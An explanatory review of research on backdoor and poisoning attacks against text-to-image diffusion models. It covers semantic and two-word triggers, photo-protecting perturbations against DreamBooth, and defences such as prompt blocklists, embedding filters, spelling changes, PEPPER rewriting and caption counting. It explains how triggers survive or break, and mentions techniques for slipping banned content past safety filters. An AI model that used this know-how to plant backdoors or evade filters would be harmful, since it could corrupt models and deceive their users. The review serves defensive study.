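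The restraint may make the problem worse. It keeps the edit from relying on most of what the sentence shares with its own fragments, including the words "cat" and "butterfly" on their own. The edit may then depend largely on features peculiar to that one sentence, such as the positions of the words. Similarly, in the earlier toy example, protecting a close neighbour of the poisoned prompt made the effect depend on the small differences between the two.

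These explanations are inferences. The two attacks also differ in method, since Wu and colleagues trained on pictures and Chen and colleagues matched keys and values directly.

### What happens when part of the meaning is missing

Chen and colleagues also tested sentences that lacked one part of the trigger. The table gives the share of false activations on SDXL, with one of their example prompts for each case.

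| Missing part | Example | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 37.8% |
| Scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 30.0% |
| Object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 0% |

Without the restraint, the rate of false activations was about 78% to 81%. The restraint is therefore mainly responsible for confining the backdoor to the sentence's full meaning. Even with it, false activations are much rarer for some kinds of sentences than for others.

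The examples suggest that the butterfly matters more than the cat. The sentence without a subject and the sentence without an object both mention the yard but not the chase, and only the kind that still mentioned the butterfly, not the cat, set off the backdoor. "Butterfly" is also the only content word in every published trigger sentence for this scene, so the edit may have made the backdoor depend on that word. The cat is sometimes a "kitty" or a "feline", and the yard is sometimes a "garden".

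Another possible reason is that the trigger sentences often contain phrases like "the cat in the yard", so the fragments protect that combination well. They rarely mention a butterfly alone in a yard.

The leak for sentences without a scene is easier to understand, because the trigger sentences are themselves vague about the scene. "That cat from the yard chased the little butterfly" doesn't say where the chase took place. People might also disagree about whether "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" is an incomplete version of the trigger or a shorter paraphrase.

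A CLIP similarity cutoff low enough to include every paraphrase would also include many incomplete sentences, because sentences without the chase are on average closer to the trigger sentences than the most distant paraphrases are.

These false activations hardly affect general quality scores, because few everyday captions are about butterflies in yards. SDXL's FID rose from 29.79 to an average of 30.35.

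### Triggers made of two words

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, studied a simpler combination, a trigger made of two ordinary words such as "Einstein" and "writing". The backdoored model responds to the trigger by adding a detail the user didn't request, such as a top hat. They trained the model on poisoned pictures with varied captions, along with clean pictures whose captions contained only one of the two words.

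They tested each attack on 300 prompts with both words and 300 with each word alone. The table shows how much more often the added detail appeared than with a clean model, in percentage points.

| Trigger words | Added detail | Model | Both words | First word only | Second word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 52.6 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | SDXL | 24.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
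| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | SDXL | 59.9 | 45.0 | 22.1 |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | SD 2.0 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | SD 2.0 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 21.3 |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | SD 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The attack made the yellow wall much more common only when both words were present. The attack on "professor" was much less selective and, in practice, close to a backdoor on that single concept. The backdoored model produced a woman in 59.7% of pictures with "professor" alone and 68.5% with both words, compared with 14.7% for the clean model.

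Naseh and colleagues found that adding clean examples containing just one word of the trigger made false activations less common, as SemBD's restraint did. Attackers seem to need to explicitly train a model not to respond to part of a trigger, whether they poison the training data or edit the weights.

These backdoors also lost some strength when the wording varied. With one fixed prompt per attack, such as "a doctor reading a book", the reported rates ranged from 74.3% to 100%. On the 300 varied prompts, which included some of more than 30 tokens, they ranged from 47.4% to 80.8%. The trigger words were present in both tests, so this is further evidence that surrounding text can weaken an attack. (The two tests may not have used the same model versions.)

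### Why parts of a meaning resemble the whole

A short calculation shows why false activations are hard to avoid. Suppose that the embedding of a sentence is the sum of four vectors, for subject, action, object and scene:

x = s + a + o + p

Suppose also that the strength of the backdoor's effect is a linear function f of the embedding, with f(x) = 1 for the full trigger. Now take the four sentences that each lack one part. Every part appears in three of them, so their effects add up to

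f(x − s) + f(x − a) + f(x − o) + f(x − p) = 4f(x) − f(x) = 3

The average effect for a sentence with one part missing is therefore 0.75, whatever the edit does. A restraint could shift the effect from one part to another but couldn't lower that average. For instance, if the whole effect depended on the object, sentences without the butterfly would score 0 and sentences missing any one of the other three parts would score 1.

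The key and value projections are linear, so this calculation is a reasonable first approximation to what SemBD can do. The 0.75 is close to the false activation rate of 78% to 81% without the restraint, but this is probably a coincidence, since 0.75 measures how strong an effect is and the rate measures how often it shows. SemBD does better than the calculation suggests, at least on SDXL. This could be because a weakened effect often leaves the picture unchanged, or because real embeddings contain information beyond the sum of their parts.

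*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) supports Trager and colleagues' finding that CLIP's embeddings are often close to such sums. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds, then compared CLIP's vector for each picture with the sum of the vectors for its object and background. The average cosine similarity was 0.79 to 0.82, depending on the version of CLIP, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for image models trained with ordinary labels. They report that CLIP's text encoder behaves similarly, treating a sentence somewhat like an unordered collection of words.

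CLIP's text embeddings also record how words fit together. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP descriptions such as "blue cylinder and red cube" and trained linear classifiers to identify the colour of a particular object. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time on combinations they had not seen, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing. Classifiers still reached 85% accuracy with a text encoder trained to ignore which colour belonged to which object, so the near-perfect score somewhat overstates how much CLIP encodes. Still, the results suggest that a linear projection can pick up some information about the whole phrase that a list of its words would not contain.

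It isn't clear how much of this information SemBD uses. "The butterfly in the yard chased a cat" has the same words as a trigger sentence but a different meaning. It shouldn't activate a backdoor tied to the meaning, but it would probably activate one tied to a set of words and their synonyms. Chen and colleagues' tests cover missing parts, related scenes and unrelated prompts, but have no category for swapped roles. In a similar task tested by Koishigarina and colleagues, CLIP had to match a picture to one of two captions with the attributes swapped, and it was right only 50% to 56% of the time, barely better than chance.

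### Would this work with poisoned captions?

SemBD's attacker edits the model's weights, so they can directly set the response to every paraphrase and fragment. An attacker who can only add training data would have to teach the same distinctions with captioned pictures, and other training data might interfere. Naseh and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible for two words, though some pairs cause more false activations than others. No published study appears to have tested this approach with a four-part meaning.

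Such an attacker would find few suitable captions to poison. In a dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, Naseh and colleagues found only 1,005 captions with both "president" and "writing", and 88 with both "Einstein" and "writing". A specific four-part scene would usually be even rarer. For the same reason, few users would trigger the backdoor by chance, unless the attacker chose a scene that people often request.

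The paraphrase test may also be easier than real use. The published examples of GPT-5's sentences are grammatical and similar in style, with many adverbs such as "suddenly" and "quickly". A person might instead type "cat, butterfly, backyard, golden hour, 35mm". That prompt leaves out the chase, so it's unclear whether it should count as a paraphrase.

Both models in the tests use CLIP text encoders. An encoder that represents sentence structure more precisely might give the trigger a sharper boundary, because it would better distinguish the meaning of the whole sentence from the meanings of its parts. It might also place active and passive versions of a sentence further apart, and the attacker would then need more paraphrases to cover them.

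## Does poison that protects photographs survive a change of caption?

Poison that protects photographs usually still works when the caption changes, but it often loses some strength. People can alter their photos almost invisibly before posting them, so that a model fine-tuned on the photos learns to draw those people badly. This alteration, which researchers call a protective perturbation, is a form of poisoning. Nightshade is another form, which corrupts a concept in a general model. But with a protective perturbation, the person in the photos supplies only the pictures, and whoever fine-tunes the model writes the captions.

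Three wordings therefore matter: the caption the protector assumes when computing the alteration, the caption the fine-tuner trains with, and the query someone later types. If the training caption differs from the assumed one, the alteration may do less harm during training. If the query differs from the training caption, the question is the same as in the cat attack. Papers on protection often call both differences a prompt mismatch, but they can have different causes and remedies.

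### How a caption gets into the alteration

In *Anti-DreamBooth*, Le, Phung and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop people from using DreamBooth to make fake pictures of someone. DreamBooth trains an image model on only a few photos of the person, with a caption such as "a photo of sks person", in which the rare string "sks" serves as the person's name. To limit how much this changes the model's pictures of other people, DreamBooth also trains it on ordinary pictures captioned "a photo of person".

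The protector looks for a small alteration δ to the photo x that makes the model's usual training error as large as possible:

maximise over δ: E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t(x + δ), t, c)‖²

Here z_t is the compressed photo after t steps of added noise, ε is that noise, ε_θ is the model's estimate of it, and c is the text embedding of the assumed caption. Because the formula includes c, the search may find an alteration that is more harmful with that caption than with others.

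The protector can't know exactly what the fine-tuned model will look like, so Le and colleagues use a stand-in model. One version of their method, FSMG, trains the stand-in on clean photos and then keeps it fixed. The other, ASPL, alternates between updating the stand-in and updating the alteration to the photos. When 40 people judged sets of six generated pictures, ASPL reduced the average number of good-quality pictures per set from 4.72 to 0.42.

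### Training with an unexpected caption

In *PID*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the fine-tuner doesn't use the caption the protector expected. They protected photos of ten celebrities, assuming the caption would be "a photo of sks person". The candidate training captions were "A photo of sks person", "A photo of sks face" and "A DSLR portrait of sks person". For the mismatch result, they reported the model whose faces most resembled the real person, which is the fine-tuner's best outcome.

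The table shows the average similarity between generated and real faces on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when fine-tuning also changed the text encoder. Lower scores mean better protection. AdvDM is another method that uses the denoising error, and PID is Li, Mo and colleagues' own method. The last column is the rise in similarity divided by the original drop from the unprotected score.

| Protection | Assumed caption | Mismatched caption | Share of the effect lost |
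|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.557 | – | – |
| FSMG | 0.277 | 0.387 | 39% |
| ASPL | 0.353 | 0.412 | 29% |
| AdvDM | 0.358 | 0.407 | 25% |
| PID | 0.257 | 0.303 | 15% |

These losses probably overstate the effect of the mismatch. PID computes its alteration without any caption, so it can't be mismatched, yet its score rose by 0.046. Picking the best of several captions raises the score even if the wording makes no difference, and some captions may work better for learning a face. If these effects raised every method's score equally, the mismatch would account for 0.064 of FSMG's rise, 0.013 of ASPL's and almost none of AdvDM's. With the text encoder frozen, all three methods lost less than PID did.

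FID gives stronger evidence that the caption matters. A higher FID means better protection. The caption mismatch lowered FSMG's FID from 307 to 204. With no protection the FID was 153, so FSMG lost about two-thirds of its effect by this measure, while PID lost about a tenth. Protection probably does depend on the caption, but how much varies a lot with the method and the measure.

Changing the identifier also gives mixed results. Le and colleagues protected photos using the identifier "sks", then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with "t@t" instead. The share of generated pictures without a detectable face fell from 63% to 34%, which suggests weaker protection. But the detected faces resembled the person no more than they did with "sks" (the similarity score was 0.30, compared with 0.33 for "sks").

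### Leaving the caption out

PID avoids the problem by targeting the image encoder, which compresses a photo before the text has any influence. For each photo, the encoder produces a mean and a variance for the values in the latent grid. Li, Mo and colleagues found that shifting the mean mainly made the generated pictures look noisy, while shifting the variance mainly kept the model from learning the face. PID shifts both, so the fine-tuner trains on a distorted version of the photo whatever the caption says, though the model still has to link that distortion to some words.

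Computing the alteration with several captions at once didn't help ASPL. The face similarity under mismatched captions was 0.385 with one assumed caption, 0.407 with two and 0.401 with four. Extra paraphrases did help SemBD, but SemBD edits the model's weights, which a protector can't do. A protector can only make one small alteration to each photo, and it would have to work under every caption.

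Before PID, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Towards Prompt-robust Face Privacy Protection via Adversarial Decoupling Augmentation Framework* that assuming a fixed caption makes protection unstable. They proposed using an empty caption and adding random noise to its text embedding. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) keeps text in the computation but doesn't rely on an ordinary caption. It first searches for harmful prompt vectors, then uses them to guide the changes to the image.

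### Why the identifier may pick up the noise

*Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains the damage as a learned shortcut. In CLIP's shared space for pictures and text, the alteration moves a photo away from "person" and towards "noise", while the caption still describes a person. During fine-tuning, the model has to link the two. The identifier "sks" is rarely used, so it has little meaning of its own, and a noise pattern is easier to learn than a face. The model therefore learns that "sks" means noise.

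Several observations fit this account. In the *PID* experiments, random noise of the same strength changed the face similarity only from 0.480 to 0.479. The generated portraits are much more distorted than the altered photos, so the model isn't just copying faint noise from its training pictures. When Liu and colleagues weakened the link between identifier and noise during training, the model produced cleaner pictures.

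If the model associates the noise mainly with "sks", the words around it shouldn't matter much. DreamBooth's ordinary pictures may encourage this association, because their caption, "a photo of person", differs from "a photo of sks person" only in the identifier. The clean dog picture in the cat attack provided a similar contrast. But in their main demonstration, Liu and colleagues query the model with the sentence it was trained on, so the result doesn't show how much of the noise is tied to the identifier rather than to the rest of the sentence.

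### Protection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has paid little attention to the fine-tuner's choice of caption. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (July 2025), Ye, Chen and Wang compared eight methods, including FSMG and ASPL but not PID. They varied the strength of the alteration and tested both faces and artworks, but they kept the prompts consistent and report no test with different captions. No method was best on every measure. Results varied considerably from person to person, which is a reason for caution about the caption test with ten celebrities.

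*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, November 2026) introduces the newest method, PDM, a diffusion model that produces the alteration for a photo in about a second. The paper measures protection by multiplying the share of pictures with a detectable face by those faces' similarity to the person, so a lower score means stronger protection. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, unprotected photos scored 0.443, Anti-DreamBooth 0.311 and PDM 0.061. The best older method was PhotoGuard, which targets the image encoder and scored 0.151.

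PDM computes its alterations with an empty caption, but its protection was still strong when the fine-tuner trained on faces with the caption "a photo of sks person". The tests used no other training caption for faces, so they can't show how much PDM's protection would vary with the caption.

Park and colleagues changed the identifier to "ohwx" when they moved to other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, PDM scored 0.076, compared with 0.454 for unprotected photos. On SDXL, PDM scored 0.461, compared with 0.662 for unprotected photos, and none of the five older methods tested gave any protection. SDXL also has a different image encoder, text encoders and image generator, so the new identifier is unlikely to be the main reason protection was weaker there.

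Regenerating the protected photos may be a more serious threat than changing the caption. Park and colleagues also had large image models regenerate the photos before fine-tuning, and this removed most of the protection from every method, including PDM.

### When the query changes instead

An alteration that works well during training can still have less effect when the user words the query differently. Le and colleagues tested this on photos protected by ASPL. The assumed and training captions were both "a photo of sks person", and only the query changed. The table compares the results without and with protection.

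| Stable Diffusion | Query | Pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | "a photo of sks person" | 5% → 80% | 0.46 → 0.18 |
| | "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 8% → 17% | 0.43 → 0.28 |
| 1.5 | "a photo of sks person" | 7% → 71% | 0.49 → 0.20 |
| | "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 7% → 11% | 0.45 → 0.26 |
| 2.1 | "a photo of sks person" | 7% → 63% | 0.63 → 0.33 |
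| | "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 21% → 76% | 0.48 → 0.28 |

Le and colleagues describe the protection as consistent across versions, and the similarity scores did fall in every case. But on versions 1.4 and 1.5, most of the visible damage disappeared when the query changed, even though the new query still contained "sks". This doesn't fit well with the idea that the noise attaches only to the identifier. It also suggests some caution about the cat attack, whose template test changed the wording less and used only one version.

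Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, found a similar loss on version 1.5 with more varied queries, such as "a caricature sketch of sks person". They used BRISQUE, a measure of image quality on which higher scores mean worse pictures. Anti-DreamBooth raised the score by 18.9 points when the query repeated the training caption, but by an average of 6.4 points for nine other queries. BRISQUE doesn't measure whether the person is recognisable, so some of the better-looking pictures may still have been poor likenesses.

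Wan and colleagues' method computes the alteration with many text embeddings sampled from a region around a reference caption. Generated and real pictures of celebrities had an average similarity of 0.554 across all ten queries, compared with 0.637 for Anti-DreamBooth and 0.784 without protection. When the query repeated the training caption, the two methods did about equally well, and 68% of pictures had no detectable face under either one. The advantage seems to come from the other queries. Varying the text during the computation may help with new queries, even though averaging over a few captions didn't help ASPL with new training captions.

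In one test, Le and colleagues protected photos for the caption "a photo of sks person" but fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "a dslr portrait of sks person". When the query repeated the new training caption, 49% of pictures had no detectable face, so the protection survived the unexpected caption fairly well. When the query was "a photo of sks person", the figure was 7%, the same as for unprotected photos. Yet the similarity to the person was 0.15, lower than any score in the table, so the model was apparently drawing clean faces of somebody else.

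Le and colleagues count the low similarity as successful protection, but they don't report what a model trained on unprotected photos with the same caption would have drawn. It might also have drawn a stranger. If DreamBooth's ordinary pictures still had the caption "a photo of person", that caption differed from the training caption in both its template and its identifier. The model could then have linked both the person and the noise partly to "a dslr portrait", much as a counter-example in the toy calculation tied the effect to the wording.

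## Can a defender stop the attack by matching or rewriting prompts?

Matching or rewriting prompts can stop many backdoors whose trigger is a fixed character or phrase, but it probably does little against poison attached to an everyday concept. A service can replace a strange letter or reword "beautiful car" and still draw what the user wanted. But if the model has learned the wrong meaning for "cat", any wording that clearly asks for a cat may produce the attacker's picture.

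### Blocking known prompts

Many image services already refuse prompts that contain certain words. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use such blocklists, and that DALL-E 3 combined one with a language model that processes prompts and a classifier that checks images. These lists are meant to block harmful requests, but an operator could add known triggers to them.

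Users can get around a word list by rephrasing, so Liu and colleagues compare embeddings instead. They add a small trained network on top of the image model's text encoder. From pairs such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed", the network learns to place a prompt near a banned concept only if the prompt contains that concept. The service blocks a prompt p if

min over c of [1 − cos(h_c, h_p,c)] < γ

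where h_c is the vector for banned concept c, h_p,c is the prompt's vector when the network looks for that concept, and γ is a threshold. The operator can add concepts to the list without retraining the network.

Suppose a model has three faults: "ô" turns dogs into cats, "beautiful car" produces a dog, and "cat" produces a caricature. The operator has seen one bad prompt for each: "a phôto of a dog", "a photo of a beautiful car" and "a photo of a cat". An exact-string list holds those three sentences, and a keyword list holds "ô", "beautiful car" and "cat". A simple embedding filter blocks any prompt that a clean text encoder places close to one of the three sentences. The outcomes in the table are inferred from how such triggers behave, not measured.

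| New prompt | Bad picture? | Exact-string list | Keyword list | Embedding filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog digging a hôle in the dirt" | Yes | Misses | Catches | Probably misses |
| "a photo of a dog" | No | Allows | Allows | Probably blocks by mistake |
| "a beautiful car by the sea" | Yes | Misses | Catches | Probably catches |
| "a photo of a lovely car" | No | Allows | Allows | Probably blocks by mistake |
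| "a picture of a cat" | Yes | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| "a kitten on a sofa" | Probably | Misses | Misses | Depends on the threshold |

The exact-string list fails on every new prompt that matters. The keyword list works well for the character and the word pair. Li and colleagues, among others, have shown that both can work in many different sentences. The embedding filter compares meanings, so it suits the everyday concept best but is less suited to "ô", which adds almost nothing to the meaning of a sentence.

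The filter's results also depend on which encoder it uses. Latent Guard uses the image model's own text encoder, which Rickrolling alters. If a prompt contained the trigger, the filter would in effect be checking the attacker's substituted text. That would help if the text described something on the blocklist, but not if it described something else, such as a blue boat.

Even a perfect filter is a poor defense when the poisoned concept is common. If the service blocks every request for a cat, honest users can't generate images of cats, and an attacker who wanted to make the model useless for cats has succeeded.

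Spillover to neighbouring concepts makes this problem worse. In the model with 200 Nightshade samples, a filter would have to cover 19 concepts, the poisoned one and its 18 nearest neighbours, to stop the worst of the spillover. If it also blocked the next 52, for a total of 71, nearly two-thirds of the pictures it refused for those 52 would have been fine.

Shan and colleagues also consider a service that automatically replaces "dog" with "big puppy". They argue that this wouldn't stop Nightshade, because poisoning "dog" also corrupts "puppy" and "husky". If attackers poison enough concepts, no list can help. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one SDXL model, with 100 samples each, its FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6 (random noise scored 49.4). Images for untargeted prompts, such as "a person", became noticeably worse.

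A blocklist also requires the operator to know the triggers. Look-alike characters are the easiest case, because a service can search for unusual characters without knowing which one the attacker chose. Struppek and colleagues suggest scanning for non-Latin characters, which would find the Cyrillic "o" they used as a trigger, but they expect this to fail for emojis and acronyms. The scan would also miss "ô", an accented Latin letter. A service that refused all unusual characters would turn away people who write in Russian or Hindi. For other triggers, *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) locates suspicious words by replacing each with a bland one and checking whether generation then looks more normal. An operator could add the words it finds to a keyword list.

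### Changing a few letters

A service that doesn't know the trigger can still try to break it by slightly altering every prompt. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*. Their program first replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters. It then swaps some words for synonyms or translations, so that "white cat" might become "white gato", and finally makes random spelling changes.

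The table gives the attack success rates, with CLIP as the judge.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | An Oriya letter | 100% | 0% |
| | An Armenian letter | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% |
| | "[V]" | 100% | 0% |

The attacker had linked "beautiful car" to pictures of a Chow Chow, a breed of dog. In one sample, misspelling the phrase as "beautful car" was enough to get a picture of a car. The result for Rickrolling is even less surprising, since the program's first step removes the trigger. A service could run only that step and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

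Chew and colleagues concluded that the defence had little effect on image quality, because the FID improved slightly for all six triggers. But they calculated the FID from captions of celebrity portraits. A misspelled caption about a face probably still produces a face, and the FID might not show that the image lacked the glasses or hairstyle in the caption.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the defence against the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with settings that allowed it to alter every word. Rickrolling's success rate fell from 97.25% to 0% and VillanDiffusion's from 99.5% to 28%, much as in the original test. But the defence severely damaged the results for harmless prompts. The average CLIP score between prompt and picture fell from 23.41 to 13.27, and a similar score from BLIP fell from 60.84 to 3.26. Many of the pictures made from altered prompts evidently had little to do with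 the request.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to show that the attack they were promoting could withstand the defence. However, Chew and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested their earlier method in 2025. On an EvilEdit model with the trigger "mb pen", the defence raised the FID from about 12 to 85, and the attack still succeeded 32% of the time according to GPT-4o and 63% according to CLIP. They point out that changing letters can turn "cat" into "car" and "pen" into "pan".

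Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that uses sentence structure as its trigger. Its success rate fell from 97.5% to 35.5%. Synonyms and misspellings mostly leave the words in the same order, so some of the structure probably survived. A defence that rearranged the sentence might do better, since Zhang and colleagues found that their samples returned to normal when they reordered the words.

### Why a trigger can survive a new template but not a typo

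The phrase "beautiful car" works in many sentences but stops working if one letter is missing, because the attack depends on looking up an exact string.

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, introduced this trigger. Their attack uses Textual Inversion, which adds an entry to the text encoder's vocabulary:

1. Normally, the encoder splits "a beautiful car on a road" into separate tokens, including one for "beautiful" and one for "car".
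2. The attacker adds a new token for the whole phrase "beautiful car" and trains its vector to produce a Chow Chow.
3. Whenever the phrase appears in a prompt, the encoder uses the new token, whatever the other words are.
4. "Beautful car" doesn't match the new entry, so the encoder falls back on fragments of the misspelled word and the ordinary token for "car".

The other words don't affect the lookup, but they can weaken the effect later, when they compete with the trigger for influence over the image, as happened in long captions.

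Rickrolling works differently but is fragile in the same way. Struppek and colleagues trained the encoder on many captions containing the trigger character, always with the same target, so it learned to respond to the character in varied sentences. If a defender restores the ordinary letter, the encoder receives the tokens of a normal prompt, which it was trained to process normally.

In both cases, breaking the trigger brings back the right picture because the model still associates the ordinary token for "car" with a car. When "cat" itself is poisoned, there is no clean association to fall back on. If a misspelling is mild enough that the model still associates it with cats, the poison may well take effect too, and if the misspelling is more severe, the user won't get a cat.

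Whether the words in a trigger keep their ordinary meaning depends on the attack as well as the trigger. Huang and colleagues used "[V] car" as a trigger with two training methods and then requested ordinary cars. With Textual Inversion, 100% of the pictures showed recognisable cars. With DreamBooth, which changed the image generator, the share was between 0% and 24% across five models. Most requests for an ordinary car would still have failed on the DreamBooth models if a defender had blocked or misspelled "[V] car".

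Huang and colleagues also discuss searching the vocabulary for entries the attacker added. They consider this difficult because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries and the defender doesn't know which ones are new. This may be too pessimistic for models that use a standard CLIP encoder, since a defender could compare the model's vocabulary with the public original. But the comparison wouldn't detect attacks that only change weights.

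### Rewriting a prompt so that the picture stays the same

In 2025, Chew and colleagues proposed PEPPER, a defence that rewrites the whole prompt before the image model receives it. They argue that an attack can poison the region of embedding space around the trigger, and that synonyms are close enough to the trigger to set off the attack too. In their example, the EvilEdit model that draws a zebra for "beautiful cat" also drew one for "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat).

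This is almost the reverse of their 2024 explanation, where they found that Textual Inversion moved the trigger away from its former neighbours, such as "beautiful automobile", so these neighbours were safe substitutes. Each account could be right for a different attack. Textual Inversion adds one token and leaves the others unchanged, while EvilEdit changes projection matrices that every prompt uses. The synonym experiment in the PEPPER paper covers only EvilEdit, so it doesn't show that synonyms fail against other attacks.

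PEPPER looks for wording that is far from the original in meaning but describes something that looks the same. Written as a formula, the aim is to replace the prompt p with a new prompt p′ such that

‖E(p′) − E(p)‖ > r, while a clean model would draw similar pictures for both

where E is the text encoder and r is the radius of the poisoned neighbourhood. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage", and a "beautiful car" becomes a "metallic chariot" with glossy paint. PEPPER also adds small details, because several attacks are weaker in longer prompts.

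The formula describes PEPPER's goal, but PEPPER doesn't compute it. Instead, PEPPER instructs GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to write such a description. Nothing checks whether the new prompt has left the poisoned region, and the defender wouldn't know how large that region is.

The table compares attack success rates without and with PEPPER on Stable Diffusion, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Trigger | Short prompts | Long prompts |
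|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | An Oriya letter | 94% → 0% | 52% → 0% |
| | An Armenian letter | 99% → 0% | 59% → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 100% → 100% | 97% → 73% |
| | "sks" | 53% → 0% | 39% → 3% |
| | "[V]" | 97% → 8% | 41% → 12% |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% → 0% | 42% → 0% |
| | "[V]" | 100% → 1% | 42% → 0% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% → 21% | 5% → 5% |
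| | "mb pen" | 100% → 0% | 1% → 1% |

PEPPER almost completely stopped every attack on the text encoder. The long-prompt results for EvilEdit provide little evidence of how well the defence works, because the attack had already failed on those prompts.

The failure with "latte coffee" matters most for poisoned concepts. Most of the other triggers are strange characters, meaningless strings or phrases whose separate words keep their normal meanings. "Latte coffee" is an ordinary drink, and VillanDiffusion trained the image generator itself to respond to it. Chew and colleagues say that such attacks often hijack a wide neighbourhood around the trigger. If so, that neighbourhood may include any description still recognisable as a latte, just as the neighbourhood of a poisoned "cat" may include "kitten". "Beautiful cat" is weaker evidence for this. Its published rewrites contain the phrase "elegant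 feline", and the attack kept a fifth of its success.

No published work appears to have tested PEPPER against Nightshade or Wu and colleagues' cat attack. To escape Nightshade's spillover, a rewritten prompt would have to describe a cat in words that the encoder places about as far from "cat" as most other nouns. A long description of whiskers, fur and pointed ears may achieve this, but the model could easily draw some other animal.

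### What rewriting costs

PEPPER raised the FID by about 8 to 10 points on long prompts (from 23.4 to 31.8 for the Rickrolling models, for example). On short prompts, the increase was often larger, reaching almost 29 points for "beautiful cat". Chew and colleagues attribute this mainly to harmless changes in style. A prompt for a beautiful car leaves the lighting and composition open, so two good pictures can differ widely. That is plausible, but they don't report how well the new pictures match the original prompts, which would have been a more direct test.

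Some of the published rewrites do change the content. The string "sks" is meant to be meaningless, but it is also the name of a rifle, and GPT-4.1 turned "a photo of sks" into a description of sporting rifles on a workbench. In another example, the original caption is about a person lying on a bed, while the rewrite describes a wooden desk beside some windows. (This may be an error in the table of examples and not in the rewriting.)

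The defence has to run a language model on every prompt, but the model doesn't have to be large. With Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the attack success rate on long prompts was at most 12% for every trigger except "latte coffee", where it was 64%.

Combining PEPPER with a detector stops more attacks. UFID, a detector that flags prompts whose pictures stay too similar when the prompt is changed slightly, caught "latte coffee" reliably but missed several other triggers. Chew and colleagues report that the two together reduced every attack's success rate to zero on short prompts, but this holds only with GPT-4o as the judge. With CLIP as the judge, "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30% of the time and VillanDiffusion's "[V]" 12%.

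PEPPER's rewriting can interfere with keyword lists. It borrows its technique from research on getting banned content past safety filters by describing things that look similar, so the rewritten prompt may no longer contain the banned word. A service that uses both defences should therefore check the user's original prompt against its list.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that PEPPER leaves the backdoor in the model. Any other damage from the attack also remains. Chen and Zhu criticise defences of this type, including PEPPER, for focusing on triggers. PEPPER would also rewrite the trigger-free requests for black-and-white photos that Rickrolling spoiled, but nobody seems to have checked whether this restores the black-and-white style.

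### Counting concepts in the training captions

A company that trains its own model could look for suspicious wording earlier, in the training captions. If an attacker adds hundreds of pictures labelled "dog", the word should appear more often than expected. Shan and colleagues tested this idea against Nightshade and found that normal variation in word frequency hid most of the attacks.

They drew two random samples of 500,000 image-caption pairs, with no poison in either, from the same large dataset, compared how often each concept appeared, and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19.2% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned samples changed the frequency by less than 30% for more than 91% of the poisoned concepts.

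An alarm set at 30% would therefore be nearly useless. Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 concepts and attackers have poisoned 100 of them. The alarm would flag at most 9 of the poisoned concepts and about 1,900 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

The result probably depends on how common the concepts are. If 300 extra pictures raise a concept's frequency by less than 30%, the dataset must already have contained more than 1,000 pictures of it. The same 300 pictures would stand out more for a rare concept, although random variation would also be larger. But attackers may not need a large increase. Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade succeeded, on average, when the poison amounted to 2% of the clean data related to the concept.

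This test also assumed that the true frequencies stay the same. In practice, they change with the news, trends and the countries the pictures come from, so a sudden rise in pictures of one animal may have an innocent cause. Counting words also can't detect an attacker who replaces the images at existing web addresses, as Carlini and colleagues described, because the captions don't change.

### Which triggers each defence suits

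Cleaning up the text is enough to stop triggers made of look-alike or invisible characters, and it barely affects other users if the service replaces the characters instead of refusing the prompt. A keyword list works when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the operator knows. If the operator doesn't know the phrase, PEPPER is a better choice than random spelling changes, particularly when the attack is in the text encoder.

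Sentence-structure triggers should be vulnerable to any rewriting that changes the grammar. PEPPER usually changes the grammar a good deal, but Chew and colleagues didn't test it against these triggers.

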